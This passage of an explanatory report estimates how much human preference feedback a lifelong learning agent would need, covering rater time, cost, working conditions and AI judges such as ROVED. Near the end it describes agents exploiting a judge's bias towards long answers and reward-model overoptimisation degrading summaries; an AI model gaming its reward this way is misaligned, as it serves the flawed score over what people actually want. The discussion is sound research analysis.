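and fitted $a$ and $b$ to each method. Two such curves reach the same height when the offline number of choices is proportional to some power of the other method's number. The two headline figures show what that power must be. Going from 20,000 to a million multiplies the new method's choices by 50, and going from 200,000 to a billion multiplies the offline ones by 5,000. The power is therefore $\ln 5{,}000 / \ln 50$, or about 2.2, so each tenfold increase with the new method would be worth a 150-fold increase offline.

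The experiments used 200,000 training prompts, so a million choices is five times the size of the data and a billion is 5,000 times its size. Extrapolating this far makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors in the fit. If the power were 1.8, a million choices would match about 230 million instead of a billion, and if it were 1.5, about 70 million.

The formula also lets the win rate climb to 100 percent, which cannot happen with ordinary prompts. One prompt in the paper asks only whether a remark is positive or negative. Once two models both answer correctly, a rater has no reason to prefer either, and the win rate on that prompt stays near 50 percent. The curves must therefore level off below 100 percent. The saving would be infinite if the offline curve levelled off first, because no number of offline choices would match a million of the new ones, and it would shrink if the new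 method's curve did. The billion mostly reflects how slowly the offline method was improving at the end of its curve, so it is a poor guide to how much feedback a good method needs.

Dividing the constant-rate estimate of 694,000 comparisons by 1,000, or even by 10, would be a mistake, because the saving is relative to a method that asks all its questions before training. The 2017 Atari agents already had feedback throughout training and an ensemble to select the pairs. The new system does both more thoroughly, with 100 networks and an update after every batch, so some saving would probably remain. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier work on choosing questions for language models at two- to fivefold, which would reduce 694,000 to between 140,000 and 350,000.

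Even that assumes the gains carry over to agents that act in the world. In these experiments, the model's answer to a prompt had no effect on what it saw next. Asghari and colleagues leave agents whose actions have delayed consequences to future work.

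## How much human work would that be?

At four seconds per answer, about the pace of the 2017 contractors, the constant-rate estimate of 694,000 comparisons would take roughly 770 hours. One full-time rater could finish in under five months. At ten minutes per answer, the same comparisons would take about 115,700 hours, or 58 working years of 2,000 hours. Raters have worked at both speeds in real projects. They picked the better of two samples in both cases, but the slower raters had more to read or watch before choosing.

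### Time per judgment

The ten-minute average comes from *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a language model to answer questions using web searches. Contractors read two answers and their sources, optionally marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then rated which answer was more useful. Comparisons were faster in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), where raters took 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. They typically made three comparisons per passage, so the average was 2.3 minutes per comparison, including reading time.

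Recent measurements vary just as much. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a simple judgment of chatbot responses took just under a minute. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared pieces of legal work, with a median time of 1.9 minutes per comparison. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about 7 minutes to choose between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. In *GDPval* (2025), experts took over an hour on average to compare finished work from their own occupations.

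| What raters compared | Time each | Hours for 694,000 | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips of a game or robot | 4 seconds | 770 | 0.4 |
| Chatbot responses | 57 seconds | 11,000 | 5 |
| Pieces of legal work | 1.9 minutes | 22,000 | 11 |
| Summaries of a book passage | 2.3 minutes | 26,600 | 13 |
| Long answers to difficult questions | 7 minutes | 81,000 | 40 |
| Answers with web sources | 10 minutes | 115,700 | 58 |
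| Professional work | 1 hour | 694,000 | 347 |

Increasing the time per comparison from four seconds to an hour multiplies the work by 900, while going from the falling-rate estimate of 15,400 comparisons to the constant-rate estimate of 694,000 multiplies it by only 45. At ten minutes each, 15,400 comparisons take about 2,600 hours, over three times as long as 694,000 comparisons at four seconds each.

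A lifelong agent would presumably require both quick and slow comparisons. A rater can see at a glance that a robot has dropped a plate, but might need a morning to judge how it ran a month-long project. Suppose nine in ten comparisons take four seconds and the tenth takes an hour. The total would then be about 70,100 hours, with the hour-long comparisons accounting for 99 percent of it. Researchers have tested most comparison-saving methods on clips a few seconds long, so the savings so far have mostly been in quick comparisons.

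When raters spend most of their time reading, it makes sense to ask them for more than one choice. In the study of long answers, raters who also marked passages in both answers took 455 seconds instead of 419. Software could then build an average of 10.4 training pairs from each session, or one for every 44 seconds of work. The pairs overlap, so they carry less information than 10.4 separate comparisons would.

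### What a judgment costs

Christiano and colleagues estimated in a footnote that an Atari run took about $25 of computing and $36 of labour. The labour figure assumes 5,000 answers in five hours at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per answer. They argued that reducing feedback further already had less to offer, because computing cost about as much as the raters. That argument depends on quick answers from people without special training. At ten minutes per answer and $50 an hour, 5,500 comparisons would cost about $46,000 in labour.

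A comparison of text costs much more than 0.7 cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of $0.10 to $0.70 per human label. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 in labour alone for a conversation with a human preference, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they were recruited, so a median comparison was worth $4 or $32, although many of the lawyers worked for free.

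Hourly rates have risen as AI companies have looked for specialists. In early December 2026, the commercial job board *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs) listed 4,968 open roles with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. People may earn less than these advertised rates suggest, especially if a project offers only a few hours.

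| Type of judgment | Price each | Price of 694,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Game clips at the 2017 minimum wage | 0.7 cents | $5,000 |
| Conversations judged by crowdworkers | $1.30 | $900,000 |
| Ten minutes at $50 an hour | $8.33 | $5.8 million |
| One hour at $400 an hour | $400 | $278 million |

### How much have people already labelled?

The largest collections of human comparisons come from work on language models, and most contain far fewer than 694,000. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries, which took thousands of hours of rater time to collect. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many comparisons added about 3.3 points. Doubling the size of the network added 1.8 points with no extra rater time.

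*WebGPT* used 21,548 comparisons, which comes to about 3,600 hours at ten minutes each. Later projects have reused the summary data, and the version that Banerjee and colleagues used has 93,000 pairs. Their largest human source has 385,000 pairs, but its creators inferred the preferences from the scores of Reddit comments instead of asking people to judge the pairs. Models got worse after training on this source, probably because a Reddit score also reflects humour and how many people saw the comment.

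Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million pairs in 2025, far more than any of these. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them, and AI judges handled the rest.

The workforce has grown too. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") reports that about 30,000 professionals work each week through Mercor, a company that sells training data. If each of them worked four hours, they could complete all 694,000 comparisons at ten minutes each. So a large AI company could obtain even 58 working years of feedback, at least for one agent.

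Much of this work has shifted from comparing answers to writing detailed criteria for a good answer, which AI companies now pay professionals to do. Software can then apply the criteria repeatedly. Comparisons may still be the better use of an expert's time. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes to score one piece of work against such criteria, over twice as long as a comparison took. Their comparisons favoured the better piece 67 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for their scores.

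### What the totals leave out

An agent needs its feedback while it is learning, so the 58 working years of rating have to be done during that time. At 5.94 comparisons per hour and ten minutes per comparison, a rater would have to work for 59 minutes of every hour that the agent is active. If the agent is active for 16 hours a day, this would take about three full-time raters for 20 years. If each comparison took an hour, about six people would have to be working whenever the agent was active.

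Simulation would leave people less time to give feedback. The 2017 Atari agents played 926 hours of game time in about a day. At that speed, a 20-year life would take about four months, and about 115 people would have to judge for eight hours every day to keep up. Scheduling was a problem in 2017 even with only five hours of feedback, as the Hopper robot's progress became irregular when one contractor didn't follow the usual schedule.

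Training and checking raters also takes time. For the summaries project, raters first completed paid training that showed them the researchers' choices and reasons. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions came from a shared pool that let the researchers compare raters. If such questions serve only as checks, they add 11 to 25 percent to the rating work. The team also ran office hours and a chat room where raters could discuss difficult cases.

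They also checked for drift in the raters by including the same kind of comparison in most batches and seeing whether the answers changed. The answers stayed about the same throughout the project. Over 20 years, they would almost certainly change somewhat, since few raters would stay that long. The check would then show the change, but not whether new raters had misunderstood the task or people now wanted something different.

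A large amount of feedback can also come largely from very few people. In *WebGPT*, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data, so the model learned their tastes more than anyone else's.

The budget looks smaller if many robots share a reward model. Copying the model costs almost nothing, so $5.8 million split among 10,000 household robots would come to $580 each. Sharing also makes rare mistakes easier to catch. If every robot makes a certain mistake once, it happens 10,000 times, and a random sample of 0.55 percent of their behaviour would include about 55 examples. But the robots would together accumulate 20 years of experience in less than a day, so raters would have little time to respond before a bad reward affected many homes. A shared model also can't learn what time one family wants to get up from another family's feedback.

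### Raters' pay, security and exposure to harm

The people who worked on the earlier, smaller projects were mostly content. Contractors for *WebGPT* earned an hourly wage rather than a per-task rate, and the vast majority of those who answered its surveys said they enjoyed the work and the pay was fair, though a significant minority found the work repetitive. The surveys covered only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so they left out anyone who quit before then.

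Accounts from 2026 are less positive. 凤凰网 follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost marketing work to AI and then joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. Mercor required her to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose AI she was training. She liked the work and the pay, but two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor later said it had been cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting set for 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Like most of the workers in the feature, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

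Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in their spare time. Many of them probably can't afford to turn down a bad contract. Pay depends heavily on the employer. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform advertising $300 an hour to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance, and another advertising $24.

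Insecure contracts are a problem for the agent as well as the workers. A lifelong learner needs raters who know its history and apply stable standards, and projects that end after two days cannot provide such raters.

Some raters also have to read or watch unpleasant material. The Reddit posts in the summaries project had little moderation and often contained offensive content. Banerjee and colleagues took their $1.30 estimate from a red-teaming project, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, and AITraining.jobs lists red-teaming as a regular category of work. *WebGPT*'s survey didn't ask about distressing material, so its good results are weak evidence about how such material affects raters. An agent that acts in the world would create a similar burden, because somebody would have to watch the clips of injuries and near misses from which its reward model learns that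 injuries are bad.

### How an AI judge answers

An AI judge removes the rater from most of these questions. For a robot, the judge is usually a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the following procedure:

1. Software takes the first, middle and last frame of each segment.
2. The model receives both sets of frames with a description of the task, describes each set and compares them.
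3. A second prompt turns this discussion into a choice of one segment.

Training then continues as if a person had answered. Three frames take little compute to process, but they can miss a brief event. If a robot bumps into a child between two frames and the child has moved away by the last frame, the judge has no evidence of the collision.

Vision-language models can also rank a whole list of outcomes at once, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which used such rankings to train robots to manipulate objects. The reward model then needs a formula for lists, called the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the best outcome wins against all the others, the next best wins against those that remain, and so on:

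$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp \hat r_i}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp \hat r_j}$$

For three outcomes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is $0.665 \times 0.731$, or about 49 percent. With two outcomes, the formula reduces to the one from 2017. Five outcomes can be ranked in 120 different orders, so a ranking of five can carry up to 6.9 bits, compared with one bit for a two-way choice.

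### Robot arms with fewer human answers

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* presents ROVED, a method that combines fast but unreliable judgments from an embedding model with slow but accurate ones from a teacher. The embedding model converts a task description and a camera image into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. An image of an open door should score higher for "open the door" than an image of a closed one. Of two segments of behavior, the model picks the one whose images have the higher total score.

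ROVED then checks each answer against the reward model. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the answer. If the reward model gave that answer less than a one in 1,000 chance, ROVED reverses it. It treats pairs in between as uncertain, and the teacher answers up to 32 of them from each batch of 128. The teacher's answers also improve the embedding model.

On eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched or beat PEBBLE with 50 to 80 percent fewer human answers. The reduction reached 90 percent when the embedding model had already learned a related task, with ROVED needing 2,500 answers compared with PEBBLE's 25,000. The embedding model had no meaningful success on its own, so the remaining answers were essential.

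The researchers also had to keep improving the judge with those answers. When they stopped updating the embedding model, the robot's success rate rose at first and then fell, because of the same distribution shift that ruined the Pong agent. An AI judge for a lifelong learner would therefore need new human answers for as long as the agent kept changing.

No human raters appear in the reported experiments, so the saving is measured in answers from a simulated teacher. In some runs, the teacher was a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took about five seconds per answer. It was no faster than the contractors in 2017, although a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. The embedding model took less than a hundredth of a second.

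### How often do AI judges agree with people?

On language tasks, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

| Task | Two people agree | AI judge agrees with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (Banerjee and colleagues) | 80% | 72–76% |
| Summaries (Banerjee and colleagues) | 60% | 66–78% |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 66% |

Each row from Banerjee and colleagues is based on 50 comparisons, judged by two of the paper's authors. With so few comparisons, each percentage could easily be off by ten points or more.

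Legal work gave weaker results. Yang and colleagues ranked three levels of quality on each of 30 tasks, using either lawyers' comparisons or an AI judge's. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, GPT-5.4's rankings had an average correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers'. A smaller version of the model reached 0.611, but it may not be the better judge, because a single swap changes the correlation a lot when each ranking has only three items. The lawyers' judgments were also an imperfect standard, since each lawyer agreed with the majority of the others only 66 percent of the time.

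Low agreement between raters also increases the amount of human work needed. If raters agree 73 percent of the time, as in *WebGPT*, and all disagreement comes from independent mistakes, it takes nearly three of their answers to replace one error-free answer.

### What cheap judgments can buy

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback at equal cost. An AI-judged pair cost one or two cents, including generating the text. Nearly all of that was spent on judging, because they ran the AI judge 32 times on each pair, with the two answers in random order, and took the majority vote.

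AI feedback was much better value at first. Models trained on it made most of their gains within a few hundred dollars, which buys only a few hundred human-labeled pairs, and then stopped improving. When one model's budget rose from $400 to $1,000, its win rate on chat fell from 88 to 79 percent and it broke off mid-sentence more often. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best results from AI feedback on chat, but none did on summaries. Mixing the two kinds of data worked no better than using the better kind alone.

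The AI-judged pairs also contained different text, written by a small language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who judged the pairs. Another AI judge scored the results, and it may share some of the first one's biases.

Still, at one or two cents per comparison, an AI judge could look at everything the agent does. The 20-year agent takes 6.3 billion steps, which is 126 million pairs of 25-step clips. Judging them all would cost $1.3 to $2.5 million, less than half the cost of 694,000 ten-minute human comparisons. These prices are for text, and video could cost more. With the human comparisons, a mistake that happened once would have a 99.45 percent chance of being in a clip nobody saw. The AI judge would see that clip, but it would still have to recognise the mistake, and it couldn't if the clip showed nothing wrong.

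### Errors that more votes cannot remove

A hundred raters make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. A single AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake however many questions it is asked. Banerjee and colleagues' labelling judge gave its majority answer in 92 percent of its votes on chat, so it was consistent, but a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be just as consistent.

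Language models that judge text tend to favour long answers, and some favour whichever answer comes first. Randomising the order removes only the order bias. People have a similar weakness for length. About two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for better work was associated with its length, though good legal work may need more words. A model trained on human choices can exaggerate the bias towards length. In the summaries project, people preferred improved summaries that were shorter than the originals 76 percent of the time, while the reward model preferred them only 63 percent of the time.

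Training against such a judge will push an agent toward answers that exploit the bias. When the summaries team trained models harder and harder on a reward model, the summaries first got better and then worse. Eventually, people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower. The same could happen with an AI judge, and nobody would notice without human answers to compare with the judge's.

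### Which human answers remain?

Liu and colleagues used a small amount of human work to build a large collection of pairs. People verify a core set of pairs, and a reward model is tested on that set. For each pair it gets wrong, software finds up to eight similar unverified pairs and sends them to several language models, along with examples of human choices on similar questions. After eight rounds, the rest of the collection needs no human work. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on it over nine months, and the full collection has at least 80 pairs for each one they verified. The best reward model trained this way beat all other open ones on seven benchmarks.

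People would have to judge about 8,700 of 694,000 comparisons at a ratio of one in 80, which would take 1,450 hours at ten minutes each. ROVED's saving of 50 to 80 percent would leave them between 139,000 and 347,000 comparisons, or 12 to 29 working years. The estimate of 8,700 is probably too optimistic for a lifelong learner, because Liu and colleagues worked with a fixed collection of text, while an agent in the open world keeps producing new kinds of behaviour.

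The remaining questions are also likely to be the slow ones. In the earlier example, nine in ten comparisons took four seconds each and the tenth took an hour. An AI judge that handled only the quick ones would remove 90 percent of the comparisons but only 1 percent of the hours. To save much human time, it would have to be reliable on work that experts need an hour to assess, and experts agree on such work only 71 percent of the time.

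People would also have to supply their own preferences. *PERSONAJUDGE* tries to imitate how particular individuals judge chatbot responses. The most useful data came from recordings of people explaining their reasoning, but recording raised the time per item from one minute to about six. Each of the 21 participants judged 100 items per dataset, which is roughly ten hours of work at that pace. A household of four would need about 40 hours to give a robot the same amount of data per person, and would have to spend more time whenever their preferences changed.
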